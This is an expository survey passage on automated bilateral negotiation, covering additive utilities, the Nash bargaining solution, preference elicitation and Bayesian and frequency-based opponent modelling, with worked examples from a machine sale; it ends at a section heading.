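# Learning other agents' preferences during negotiation, and how a negotiator's model of its environment limits its success

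## The basic concepts of bargaining with private preferences

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict look for an agreement that each prefers to no agreement. People negotiate over wages and treaties, and computer programs now negotiate on people's behalf. Each party knows what it wants and what it can do if the talks fail, but it usually has to infer the same facts about the other side from offers, refusals and talk while making offers of its own.

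In a simple negotiation, a workshop wants to buy a machine from a manufacturer, and the two must agree on a price and a delivery date. Negotiation researchers call each matter to be settled an issue. Each issue has a set of options, here €100,000, €110,000 or €120,000 for the price and 2, 6 or 10 weeks for delivery. A deal fixes one option per issue, so nine deals are possible. The buyer prefers a low price and early delivery. The seller prefers a high price and, because its production line is busy, late delivery.

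### Utility, issue weights and the Pareto frontier

A utility function assigns every deal a number, and the number is higher the more a party likes the deal. Researchers usually assume an additive utility, which means that the party judges each issue separately and adds up the results:

U(ω) = w₁·v₁(ω₁) + w₂·v₂(ω₂) + … + wₙ·vₙ(ωₙ)

Here ω is the deal and ωᵢ is the option it contains on issue i. The function vᵢ gives that option a value between 0 and 1. The issue weight wᵢ is how much issue i counts in the party's utility, and the weights sum to 1. The survey *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) describes this form of utility function as the most common assumption about the structure of preferences. It is still a standard one. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin,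 Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) used it for an experiment in which 66 people bargained with a humanoid robot.

The formula is simple, but it cannot express a dependence between issues. Suppose the workshop could pay for installation only if the machine cost €110,000 or less. Early delivery of a €120,000 machine would then be worth nothing to the workshop, and no choice of weights could represent that.

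In the sale, each party values its best option on each issue at 1, the middle one at 0.5 and the worst at 0. The buyer's workshop is standing idle, so the buyer gives delivery a weight of 0.7 and price 0.3. The seller gives delivery 0.3 and price 0.7.

| Price | Delivery | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | On the Pareto frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €100,000 | 2 weeks | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes |
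| €100,000 | 6 weeks | 0.65 | 0.15 | no |
| €100,000 | 10 weeks | 0.30 | 0.30 | no |
| €110,000 | 2 weeks | 0.85 | 0.35 | yes |
| €110,000 | 6 weeks | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
| €110,000 | 10 weeks | 0.15 | 0.65 | no |
| €120,000 | 2 weeks | 0.70 | 0.70 | yes |
| €120,000 | 6 weeks | 0.35 | 0.85 | yes |
| €120,000 | 10 weeks | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |

Meeting halfway on both issues means €110,000 and 6 weeks. The buyer gets 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the seller also gets 0.5. If each party instead gets its way on the issue it cares about more, the price is €120,000 and delivery takes 2 weeks. The buyer then gets 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the seller gets 0.7 by the same calculation.

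The gain comes entirely from the difference between the weights. If both parties had put 0.7 on price, their utilities would add up to exactly 1 in all nine deals, so whatever one gained the other would lose. A seller who wrongly believes the buyer has the same weights has no reason to look for the better deal. Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024), in *Integrative Negotiation*, retell the classic illustration from a 1925 lecture by the management theorist Mary Parker Follett: two sisters cut an orange in half and later found out that one had needed only the peel and the other only the juice.

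The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that cannot be improved for one party without making the other worse off. Five of the nine deals lie on it, but the even split does not. Each party knows only its own column of utilities in the table, so neither can tell which deals are on the frontier.

A negotiator that doesn't know the other party's preferences can make a concession that leaves both worse off. A concession is a move to an offer that gives the party making it less utility than its previous offer. Suppose the seller has asked for €120,000 and delivery in 6 weeks. To concede, it drops the price to €110,000 but asks for 10 weeks. The seller's utility falls by 0.2, and so does the buyer's, because the buyer cares mostly about delivery time. Keskin and colleagues, who classify moves by their effect on both parties, call this kind "unfortunate". If the seller had instead kept its price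 and promised delivery in 2 weeks, its utility would have fallen by only 0.15, and the buyer's would have risen from 0.35 to 0.7.

### Reservation values and the zone of possible agreement

A party's reservation value is the utility it gets without a deal, and so the least it should accept. Suppose the buyer could instead get a used machine worth 0.3 to it, and the seller could instead take another customer's order worth 0.4 to it. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) defines the zone of possible agreement, for any number of issues, as the set of deals that each side prefers to its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). Three deals in the table qualify: the even split, €120,000 with 2 weeks, and €120,000 with 6 weeks.

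The parties' alternatives can change during the negotiation, which changes the zone of possible agreement. If a second supplier made the buyer an offer worth 0.6, only the deal at €120,000 and 2 weeks would remain in the zone. If that offer were worth more than 0.7, the zone would be empty, and the buyer and the seller could negotiate for weeks even though no agreement was possible.

Sebenius also counts "keep negotiating" among the alternatives to saying yes, since refusing an offer often leads to a better one and only sometimes ends the talks. The acceptance threshold, as distinct from the reservation value, is the utility an offer must reach for a negotiator to accept it now. A buyer with a reservation value of 0.3 may well hold out for 0.6 in the first week and settle for less in the fourth.

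### The Nash bargaining solution

The buyer and the seller rank the three deals in the zone differently, so something still has to select one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule. Write U_B and U_S for the utilities of buyer and seller, and r_B and r_S for their reservation values. Among the deals that leave neither party below its reservation value, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal ω that maximises

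(U_B(ω) − r_B) × (U_S(ω) − r_S)

The product is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for €120,000 and 2 weeks, 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 for €120,000 and 6 weeks, and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the even split.

Nash derived the product rule from conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out four of them. The outcome must lie on the Pareto frontier. Parties in symmetrical positions must get equal utility. Measuring one party's utility on a different scale must not change the deal. Ruling out deals that the parties did not choose must not change their choice either. The product rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions, provided the parties may also agree to settle a matter by lottery.

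Because of the condition about scales, applying the rule never requires comparing one party's utility with the other's. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter a few belongings. Their utilities are additive, and the solution raises Bill's by 12 and Jack's by 5. These gains don't show that Bill did better, since the two scales have no common unit.

The solution depends on the exact shape of the preferences. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, they settle at one half. If the candidate dislikes risk, so that its utility is the square root of t, the tariff falls to one third, which benefits the Union. The candidate still ranks every tariff as before, so an observer who knew only that ranking would predict the wrong deal.

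Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences. Negotiators who lack this knowledge cannot compute the Nash product, so researchers mostly use his solution to evaluate deals after they are made. Keskin and colleagues, for example, measure the distance between the utilities of the actual deal and those of the Nash solution. For the even split in the machine sale, that distance is about 0.28.

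### Taking turns under a deadline

The alternating-offers protocol is the standard set of rules for two-party bargaining between programs. One party opens with an offer. The other can accept, walk away or make a counter-offer, which passes the turn back (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017, *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*). The deadline may be a number of rounds or an amount of time. If it passes without an acceptance, the negotiation fails and each party gets its reservation value. Some scenarios add a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which reduces the utility U of a deal struck at time t to U × δᵗ, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. With δ = 0.8, a deal worth 0.7 at the start is worth about 0.63 halfway through.

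In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining in which two perfectly rational parties alternate offers and lose something with every delay. They reach essentially the deal that Nash's rule selects, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) bases an efficiency benchmark for negotiating agents on this result. Parties in models of this type can work out their best strategy by analysis and do not need to learn about each other as they negotiate.

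When parties have to learn each other's preferences, the deadline also limits how much evidence they can gather. With unlimited time, a negotiator could try one proposal after another until it had mapped the other side's preferences. According to the survey by Baarslag and colleagues, two people may exchange as few as ten offers in a negotiation, while two programs may exchange thousands in under a minute. People make up for some of the difference by talking.

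### What there is to learn about the other side

A negotiator can use the other side's issue weights to decide what to trade. A seller who knows that the buyer gives delivery a weight of 0.7 can offer faster delivery and keep its price. The seller can find deals near the Pareto frontier without knowing anything about the buyer's alternatives.

Option values are separate from issue weights, because a party can be right about how much an issue matters to the other side and wrong about which option the other side prefers. A buyer obviously wants a lower price, but may not want the earliest delivery. If its hall is still under construction, it may want the machine in week 6 and have nowhere to put it in week 2. The seller would then waste effort by delivering fast, on the issue that matters most to the buyer.

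A negotiator that knows its opponent's reservation value knows how much it can demand and whether there is any point in continuing. When the parties negotiate only over price, a seller needs only this value to know which offers the buyer could accept. When they negotiate over several issues, such as price and delivery, the seller must also know how the buyer ranks combinations of them.

The other side's strategy and deadline concern its future behaviour. A negotiator who can predict how fast the other party will lower its demands knows whether to wait for a better offer, and can concede at the same rate. If the buyer must sign by Friday and the seller has until the end of the month, the seller can stall, because parties tend to concede heavily just before their own deadline.

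An opponent model is a negotiator's estimate of any of these things. It is part of the negotiator's environment model, which is everything the negotiator assumes about the other side, the rules, the deadline and the alternatives to a deal. A seller can estimate the buyer's weights perfectly and still negotiate badly because it wrongly counts on a second customer to buy.

### Why the parties do not simply tell each other

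Chang and colleagues quote the economist William Stanley Jevons, who in 1879 described a buyer trying to find out the seller's lowest price while hiding his own highest one. The machine sale shows why a buyer would hide its limit. If the seller learns that the buyer's reservation value is 0.3, it can refuse everything except €120,000 and 6 weeks, which leaves the buyer with 0.35 where it might have had 0.7. The same fear gives parties a reason to hide or distort their issue weights, and they may well end up at the even split as a result.

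Language models sometimes reveal their reservation prices when they bargain. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house, each against a copy of itself in 100 negotiations. The seller could accept no less than 225,000 dollars and the buyer could pay no more than 235,000. When the parties exchanged only numbers, sellers run by GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed their reservation price early, and their median deal was 225,000 dollars, the worst price they could accept. People in the same setting settled at 230,000. The experiment does not establish that the disclosure caused the low price. The buyers in all four models opened at 225,000 anyway, and when the parties could write freely, sellers run by GPT-4.1-nano also revealed their reservation price early but still got a median of 228,500.

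### The three parts of an automated negotiator

Negotiating programs have to make a decision at every turn. Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, examined 21 programs from an annual competition and found that most of them fit a design with three parts. The bidding strategy sets how much utility to demand and proposes an offer. The opponent model estimates how much the other side would like a given offer. The acceptance rule determines whether to accept the other side's offer.

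Suppose the seller in the machine sale is such a program, and the buyer has just offered €110,000 and 2 weeks, which is worth 0.35 to the seller. The program first updates its opponent model with this offer. Its bidding strategy currently aims for a utility of about 0.7, and two deals come close: €120,000 with 2 weeks (0.70) and €110,000 with 10 weeks (0.65). The seller values these almost equally, but the opponent model, if accurate, puts the buyer's utility at about 0.7 for the first and 0.15 for the second, so the program selects the first. The acceptance rule then compares the buyer's offer with the program's planned offer. Since 0.35 is less than 0.70, the program rejects the buyer's offer and sends its own.

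Without an opponent model, the program could do no better than choose randomly between the two deals. But the model only influences which of the similar offers the program sends. The bidding strategy set the level of 0.7. Baarslag and colleagues point out that a program that predicts the buyer's preferences very well can still do badly if it concedes far too quickly.

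## What an offer, a refusal or a hypothetical question reveals

A negotiator builds its opponent model from the other side's choices and statements. The simplest evidence is a choice between two deals. A party that picks one deal over another values the first at least as highly as the second, which rules out some of the preferences it might have had.

### Inequalities on the issue weights

Suppose a new buyer approaches the manufacturer in the machine sale. The price can now range from €100,000 to €120,000, and delivery can take from 2 to 10 weeks. On each issue, the buyer's value falls evenly from 1 at the best end to 0 at the worst. The seller knows all this but doesn't know w, the weight the buyer gives to price. The buyer's weight for delivery is 1 − w.

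The seller says it would consider two packages: €100,000 with delivery in 8.4 weeks, or €108,000 with delivery in 3.6 weeks. To the buyer, the first has the values (price 1, delivery 0.2) and the second (0.6, 0.8). The buyer proposes the first. If it simply proposed the one it prefers, then

w·1 + (1 − w)·0.2 ≥ w·0.6 + (1 − w)·0.8

which simplifies to w ≥ 0.6. The buyer then says that it would take €110,000 and 2 weeks, or (0.5, 1), over its own proposal. This means that 1 − 0.5w ≥ 0.2 + 0.8w, so w is at most about 0.615. Two choices have pinned the weight down almost exactly.

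The same reasoning applies with more issues. If a party picks deal a over deal b, the sum of wᵢ·(vᵢ(aᵢ) − vᵢ(bᵢ)) over all issues cannot be negative, so every choice rules out some of the possible weights. Vetschera (2009), in *Learning about preferences in electronic negotiations*, proposed a volume-based measure of how much preference information an observer can infer during a negotiation. With two issues the volume is a length, which in the example fell from 1 to 0.4 and then to about 0.015.

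The result depends on the assumption that the buyer proposed the package it prefers. Suppose the buyer's price weight w is really 0.5, so that the first package is worth 0.6 to it and the second 0.7. Suppose also that it thinks the seller will accept the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, and that it gets nothing if the seller refuses. The first package then has the higher expected utility (0.30 against 0.28), so the buyer proposes it, and the seller wrongly concludes that w is at least 0.6.

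### A counter-offer as a gamble

A refusal is harder to interpret because the party that refuses is choosing only a chance of another deal. Restificar and Haddawy (2003) turned this idea into a method for inferring preferences in *Constructing Utility Models from Observed Negotiation Actions*. Their longer paper, *Inferring implicit preferences from negotiation actions*, gives the proofs.

In their example, two parties haggle over a single price. The buyer opens at $45 and the seller at $66. Several concessions later the seller asks $57 and the buyer insists on $54. The buyer could have had the item for $57, but it preferred a gamble in which the seller either accepts $54 or lets the talks fail. If p is the buyer's own estimate of the chance of failure, its counter-offer implies that

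U($57) < (1 − p)·U($54) + p·U(no deal)

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure outcome that a person likes exactly as much as the gamble. Here it must lie between $54 and $57. The buyer chose the gamble over paying $57, but would rather pay $54 for certain because the talks might fail. The buyer would therefore also refuse any price above $57 and accept any price below $54.

The inequality also limits the buyer's utility function. If U($54) is 1 and U(no deal) is 0, the counter-offer implies that U($57) is below 1 − p. If the buyer would have to pay $69 elsewhere without a deal, U($57) is 0.8 for a risk-neutral buyer, whose utility falls evenly with the price, and higher for a risk-averse one. If the buyer thinks the chance of failure, p, is 10%, U($57) is below 0.9, and the buyer may be risk-neutral or somewhat risk-averse. If the buyer thinks it is 40%, U($57) is below 0.6, and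 the buyer must like risk.

The seller doesn't know p, so it cannot tell a cautious buyer who expects the seller to give in from a gambler who expects the talks to collapse. Restificar and Haddawy train a small neural network to predict whether the buyer will prefer its own counter-offer to a given price, without trying to distinguish the two kinds of buyer. The network's inputs are the two prices and what the buyer would lose if the talks failed.

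They tested the network on 97 simulated negotiations with about five exchanges each. Some of the buyers were averse to risk and others liked it. For every exchange they generated 100 training prices below the interval and 100 above it. When the gap between offer and counter-offer averaged 24% of the price range, the network correctly predicted about 72% of the time whether the buyer would prefer an offered price to the gamble. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions were worse when the gap was wider, and an opening exchange such as $45 against $66 gives almost no information about where the certainty equivalent lies.

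These buyers were programs that followed the decision rule the method assumes, so the figure doesn't show how well the method would work on people. One especially doubtful part of the rule is that a buyer breaks off the talks as soon as the seller's offer is no better than having no deal. This implies that a buyer who counters an opening price of $66 would rather pay $66 than go without, but real buyers often counter an opening price that they would never pay.

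### Inferring sellers' limits on eBay

Economists who infer private information from behaviour have often assumed an equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best response to the other's. This lets them infer what a party must have wanted from what it did. Millions of amateur sellers are unlikely to bargain this way. In *Inferring Private Valuations from Behavioral Data in Bilateral Sequential Bargaining* (2023), Cui and Yu tried to avoid the assumption when estimating each seller's valuation of an item, meaning the seller's reservation value in money.

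Cui and Yu assume only that sellers avoid strictly dominated strategies, which are choices that leave a seller worse off than some alternative whatever the buyer does. From this they derive an interval for each valuation. Suppose a seller has several copies of a book. It accepts €22 from one buyer, so its valuation is at most €22. With another buyer it never asks less than €25, turns down a last offer of €18, and makes no sale. They infer that the valuation is at least €18, so the interval is €18 to €22.

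The lower limit is less secure than they suggest. Under the rules they describe, the seller's own price still stands after it refuses an offer, and the buyer may yet accept that price. A seller with a valuation of €15 could reasonably refuse €18 in the hope of getting €25. Its refusal would be a gamble of the kind Restificar and Haddawy analyse, and its true valuation would lie below the interval.

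The intervals alone leave many valuations possible, so Cui and Yu also learn how sellers behave. A neural network takes a valuation and the offers so far and predicts the seller's next decision. They train it both to match the decisions sellers made and to imply valuations inside the intervals. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible valuation, given everything the seller did. Because sellers bargain in different styles, Cui and Yu first use an algorithm to sort them into groups, then train a separate network for each group.

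In simulations, estimated valuations can be compared with the true ones. Cui and Yu generated two data sets, each with 900 sellers, about 120,000 negotiations and valuations between 10 and 98. Their method had a mean squared error of about 13 on one and 15 on the other, or a typical error of just under 4. Using the midpoint of each interval as the estimate, with no learning, gave mean squared errors of 41 and 43, or a typical error of about 6.5.

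The real data came from eBay's Best Offer system and covered 32,099 sellers and 358,641 negotiations. No one recorded what the items were worth to the sellers, so Cui and Yu checked their inferred valuations indirectly. They found that 89.0% of the valuations fell inside the intervals, but this is a weak test because any number inside the interval would pass it. The other check uses two secret prices that sellers can give eBay, which automatically accepts offers above the higher price and declines offers below the lower one. The inferred valuation lay between these prices in 77.0% of cases, compared with about 65% for the midpoint of the interval.

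Learning the sellers' behaviour therefore helped, though less than in the simulations. The secret prices are also closer to acceptance thresholds than to reservation values. A seller who would accept €15 if necessary may well tell eBay to decline every offer under €20.

### What a hypothetical question adds

A hypothetical question lets a negotiator choose which options to compare, whereas ordinary haggling shows it only the choices that happen to come up. The seller in the machine sale asked such a question and learned that the buyer would take €110,000 and 2 weeks over €100,000 and 8.4 weeks. Before this, the seller knew only that w lay between 0.6 and 1, and the answer narrowed that to between 0.6 and 0.615. The seller was lucky to get this answer, which had a chance of about 4% if all values in the original range were equally likely. The opposite answer would have shown only that w was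 at least 0.615.

A better question splits the remaining range in half. The seller could ask whether the buyer prefers €110,000 and 2 weeks (0.5, 1) to €106,000 and 8.4 weeks (0.7, 0.2). A buyer with a price weight of exactly 0.8 is indifferent between them, so either answer leaves a range of 0.2. Five such questions, each halving the remaining range, would reduce it to 0.0125 whatever the answers.

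A buyer's answer to a hypothetical question is not binding. If the buyer proposes a package it doesn't want, the seller may accept it, but a false answer carries no such risk and may even bring the buyer a better deal. For this reason, Restificar and Haddawy think a negotiator cannot simply ask its opponent gamble questions. The seller can make the answer more credible by offering two packages at once and promising to honour whichever the buyer picks, but it can then ask only about deals it is willing to sign.

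Honest answers can also be poor predictors of later choices. Vetschera compared the preferences people stated before bargaining on Inspire, an online negotiation system, with what they did in thousands of negotiations there. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* reports that in about 25% of cases, their behaviour did not fit the utility function derived from their statements. It also describes a data set in which 60.2% of agreements were inefficient by the negotiators' stated preferences, yet only 20.8% of negotiators were willing to accept a supposedly better deal that the system proposed afterwards.

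Its explanation is that preferences may change during a negotiation, but the figures would fit equally well if people had described their preferences inaccurately from the start. In either case, a negotiator should treat a stated preference as evidence that might be wrong, not as a firm limit on the weights. Methods that weigh many offers by probability can do this.

### When a program should question its own user

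A program that negotiates for someone has to learn that person's preferences as well as the opponent's. Its user has no reason to mislead it, but may lose patience with its questions, which researchers model by deducting utility for each one. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* distinguishes questions asked before the negotiation from those asked during it, when the program can better estimate which deals are achievable.

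Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, worked out when a question is worth asking. In their example, a program is buying software for Alice and the negotiation is almost over. Having no software is worth 0.2 to her, and each question reduces the value of her outcome by 0.2. The supplier has offered one deal that could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her, and another that could be worth anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A third deal would be worth 0.8 to 0.9, but there is only a 50% chance that the supplier would agree to it.

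The program calculates an index z for each deal. It treats the value of pursuing the deal as a random quantity X, which allows for the chance that the supplier refuses, and it finds the z at which

E[max(X − z, 0)] = cost of the question

A deal's index, z, is the guaranteed utility at which the program would be indifferent between asking about the deal and not asking. The program asks about the deal with the highest index and stops once it has a guaranteed utility above every remaining index. Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 that this rule is optimal for a searcher who pays to open closed boxes and keeps the best prize.

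The indices are about 0.37 for the first deal, 0.30 for the second and 0.325 for the third. The program should therefore ask about the first deal first, even though on average it is worth no more than the second. Alice might value it very highly, and if she doesn't, the program has only wasted a question. If Alice values the first deal above 0.325, the program accepts it. Otherwise the program asks about the third deal and then proposes it.

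The rule is optimal only because Baarslag and Gerding forbid the program to propose or accept a deal whose exact value it hasn't asked about, so that Alice never ends up with less than her reservation value of 0.2. But the third deal is worth at least 0.8 to her. If the program could propose it without asking, her expected utility would be 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.525. Under the rule, it is about 0.35 after subtracting the cost of the questions.

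Baarslag and Gerding then ran simulations with 200 scenarios of ten possible deals each. With a penalty of between 0.1 and 0.7 per question, their rule did better than asking at random, asking about everything, or asking about the deals with the highest expected value. When the penalty was above about 0.65, the best course was to ask nothing and break off the negotiation. The simulated programs started with correct probabilities for the user's utilities and the opponent's answers, which a real program would have to estimate.

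In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017), the program may propose deals it is unsure about. A question is then worth the improvement it is expected to make to the program's plan of offers. The paper's example is a household whose program can offer a neighbour two energy deals, one after the other. Suppose deal x is worth 0.7 to the household and deal y is equally likely to be worth anything between 0.5 and 1. The neighbour would accept x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.5. Since y is worth 0.75 on average, the program plans to offer it first, and to offer x if the neighbour refuses.

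The program can ask the household whether y is worth more than 0.75. After a yes, it would still offer y first. After a no, the average for y drops to 0.625, below the 0.7 that x is worth, so the program does better to offer x first. Switching gains 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.625) = 0.03, and the household answers no half the time, so the question is worth 0.015. If x were worth only 0.6, the question would narrow the estimate of y just as much but would be worth nothing, because the program would offer y first whatever the household answered.

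*Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* (Mohammad and Nakadai, 2019) proves that a question of the form "is this deal worth more than x?" has no value if neither answer would move the deal to another place in the planned order of offers. The paper's method lets the program choose the cut-off x freely, whereas earlier methods picked from a fixed list of questions. Such a question is equivalent to asking the user to choose between the deal and a lottery. A user who says that a deal is worth more than 0.75 prefers it to a lottery with a 75% chance of the best possible deal and a 25% chance of the worst.

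In the 2020 Automated Negotiation League, part of an annual competition for negotiating programs, each program received its user's incomplete ranking of the possible deals, which included the best and the worst. For a penalty, the program could name another deal and learn its place in the ranking. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* (Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald, 2021) describes one of the finalists, agentKT, which always asked three more questions than there were issues to negotiate.

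To find out how much each issue mattered, agentKT took the user's best deal and replaced the option on one issue with the one from the worst deal. The further the deal fell in the user's ranking, the more that issue mattered. For the original buyer in the machine sale, the best deal is €100,000 and 2 weeks. Raising the price to €120,000 lowers the utility to 0.7, while delaying delivery to 10 weeks lowers it to 0.3, so the answers would show that delivery matters more. The last three questions concerned deals that agentKT was about to propose.

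Of the five finalists, agentKT reached the highest average utility, 0.664, but it also had the largest penalty for asking questions, about 0.030, and came fourth. The winner reached 0.662 with a penalty of 0.007. The two finalists with no penalty came second and fifth. The programs also bargained differently, so their placings don't isolate the effect of the questions. Ninagawa and colleagues concluded that the initial rankings probably already contained enough information, and that a program should be able to detect this and stop asking.

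## Methods that estimate preferences from a sequence of offers

A program mostly observes its opponent through the offers it makes. One offer is rarely enough to determine the opponent's preferences, so programs combine many offers and revise their estimates as new ones arrive. Bayesian methods list the preferences the opponent might have and give each a probability. Frequency methods count how often the opponent asks for each option. Both have to assume something about how the opponent concedes, and a wrong assumption can reverse the estimate. Some recent programs also use what the opponent says.

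### Listing the preferences an opponent might have

Many later Bayesian models build on a method that Hindriks and Tykhonov published in 2008 in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*. There are infinitely many additive utility functions, and a program may see only five to thirty moves before the negotiation ends, so Hindriks and Tykhonov consider only a limited set of candidate functions.

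For the issue weights, the candidates are the possible rankings of the issues. If an issue has rank r among n issues, where n is the rank of the most important one, its weight is

w = 2r / (n(n + 1))

Two issues get weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and five issues get weights from 1/15 to 5/15. A ranking is often enough to find a good trade, but the method cannot represent a buyer who cares almost only about delivery, because no weight in a two-issue negotiation can exceed 2/3.

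Each candidate for the option values has one of three shapes. The value may fall evenly from the lowest option to the highest, as a buyer's value for price does, or rise evenly, as a seller's does. It may also peak at one option and fall on both sides, as it does for the buyer whose hall is still under construction and who wants the machine in week 6. The program averages the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and the average can approximate a curve that is not among them.

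A hypothesis combines one ranking of the issues with one shape for each issue. With n issues and m possible shapes per issue, there are n!·mⁿ hypotheses. The machine sale has two issues and three possible shapes for each, which gives 2 × 9 = 18 hypotheses.

### How one offer changes the probabilities

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the offer, meaning the probability that the opponent would make this offer if the hypothesis were true. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. To calculate the likelihood, the program needs to know how much utility the opponent is demanding at the moment, and the offer doesn't reveal this. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent starts with its best deal and concedes steadily, so that its target utility at round t is

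u′(t) = 1 − 0.05·t

They then use a normal distribution for the likelihood of an offer b under a hypothesis h:

P(b | h) ∝ exp(−(u(b | h) − u′(t))² / (2σ²))

Here u(b | h) is what the offer would be worth to the opponent if h were true. The standard deviation σ represents how far the opponent may deviate from the assumed path. A hypothesis becomes more probable when the utility it assigns to the offer is close to the target.

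Suppose the original buyer in the machine sale offers €100,000 and 6 weeks. The price has a value of 1 to the buyer and the delivery date a value of 0.5. The seller knows these values but not the weights. It considers price weights of 0.7 and 0.3 equally likely and sets σ to 0.1. The table leaves out a constant factor in the likelihoods, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

| | Price weight 0.7 | Price weight 0.3 |
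| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility of the offer to the buyer | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood if the target is 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Probability after the offer | 95% | 5% |
| Likelihood if the target is 0.65 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Probability after the offer | 12% | 88% |

The same offer can lead the seller to opposite conclusions, depending on the round in which it arrives. On Hindriks and Tykhonov's path, the target is 0.9 at round 2 and 0.65 at round 7. The seller therefore becomes almost certain that price matters more to the buyer if the offer comes at round 2, but concludes that delivery matters more if it comes at round 7. This buyer's price weight is 0.3, so if it concedes faster than the seller assumes and makes the offer at round 2, the seller ends up 95% sure of the wrong weights.

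A larger σ makes the seller more cautious. With σ at 0.3 and a target of 0.9, the probability of the first hypothesis rises only to 58%, but the seller also learns more slowly when its assumption is right. If the seller considers targets of 0.9 and 0.65 equally likely, the probability ends up at 49%, so the seller learns practically nothing about the weights from the offer.

A second offer can help even if the seller doesn't know the target. Suppose the buyer follows its first offer with €110,000 and 2 weeks. The buyer's utility falls from 0.85 to 0.65 if the price weight is 0.7, but rises from 0.65 to 0.85 if the weight is 0.3. Negotiators usually lower their demands over time, so 0.7 is more likely given this order of offers, and 0.3 would be more likely if the order were reversed. The seller only has to assume that the buyer isn't raising its demands, although many programs occasionally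 do.

Some offers do not help distinguish between the hypotheses. For example, an opening offer of €100,000 and 2 weeks is worth 1 to the buyer whatever the buyer's weights are, so it is evidence only about the option values.

Later researchers tried to weaken the assumption about the concession path. Chang and Fujita (2023), in *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, argue that most existing methods work badly against a variety of opponents because they assume too much about how opponents concede. They built a more general assumption into a Bayesian model and report higher accuracy in most of their comparisons. Ma, Wu and colleagues, in *BDI-based Opponent Modeling and Strategy Generation for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, object that researchers often treat learning preferences and predicting the opponent's next moves as separate problems.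 The worked update supports this objection, since the seller cannot interpret the offer without some idea of how the buyer is conceding.

### Updating each issue separately

The number of hypotheses grows too fast for the method to be practical in larger negotiations. With five shapes per issue, five issues give 375,000 hypotheses and ten issues give about 35 trillion. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore also propose a scalable variant that keeps separate probabilities for each issue's possible weights and shapes. With eleven candidate weights (0 to 1 in steps of 0.1) and five shapes per issue, ten issues need only 160 probabilities.

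To update one part of the model, the program treats its current estimates of all the other parts as correct. Suppose the seller expects the buyer's delivery weight to be 0.5 and the value of 6 weeks to be 0.5, so delivery contributes 0.25 to the utility of the offer. If the target is 0.9, price has to contribute the remaining 0.65. The price of €100,000 has a value of 1, so the candidate weights 0.6 and 0.7 gain the most probability. Any error in the delivery estimate directly affects the estimated price weight. The program has to calculate every update from the old estimates, because otherwise the result would depend on which issue it updated first.

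In a sale with four issues and 810,000 possible deals, a seller program using the full method reached a deal worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to the buyer. A program that conceded without an opponent model got 0.64 and left the buyer with 0.56. The scalable variant also beat simple concession in a negotiation with ten issues and about 7 million possible deals. But when the variant started with no knowledge of the domain, it made some large moves that left both parties worse off. Hindriks and Tykhonov used the same opponent strategy in all these comparisons, so their results don't show how well the method works against an opponent that concedes very differently.

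### Counting options and changes

A frequency method needs no list of hypotheses. *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017) describes the most popular version, which comes from a negotiating program called HardHeaded. The program estimates an option's value by counting how often it appears in the opponent's offers and dividing by the count of the most frequent option. If the opponent asks for a Dell laptop 20 times, a Mac 15 times and an HP 10 times, the estimated values are 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The program gives all issues equal weight at first, then raises an issue's weight whenever the opponent leaves it unchanged from one offer to the next.

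Suppose the buyer in the machine sale makes three offers:

1. €100,000 and 2 weeks
2. €110,000 and 2 weeks
3. €120,000 and 2 weeks

The seller's program gives each issue a starting score of 0.5 and adds 0.1 each time the issue stays the same. Delivery stays the same twice and reaches 0.7, while price remains at 0.5. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.58 for delivery and 0.42 for price. The true weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the program ranks the two issues correctly.

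The option values are less useful. Delivery in 2 weeks appears in all three offers and gets a value of 1, while 6 and 10 weeks get 0. Each price appears once, so all three get a value of 1, as if the buyer didn't care what it paid. The program would normally count hundreds of offers, but more offers help only if the buyer keeps proposing the options it likes best.

### Why late concessions mislead the counts

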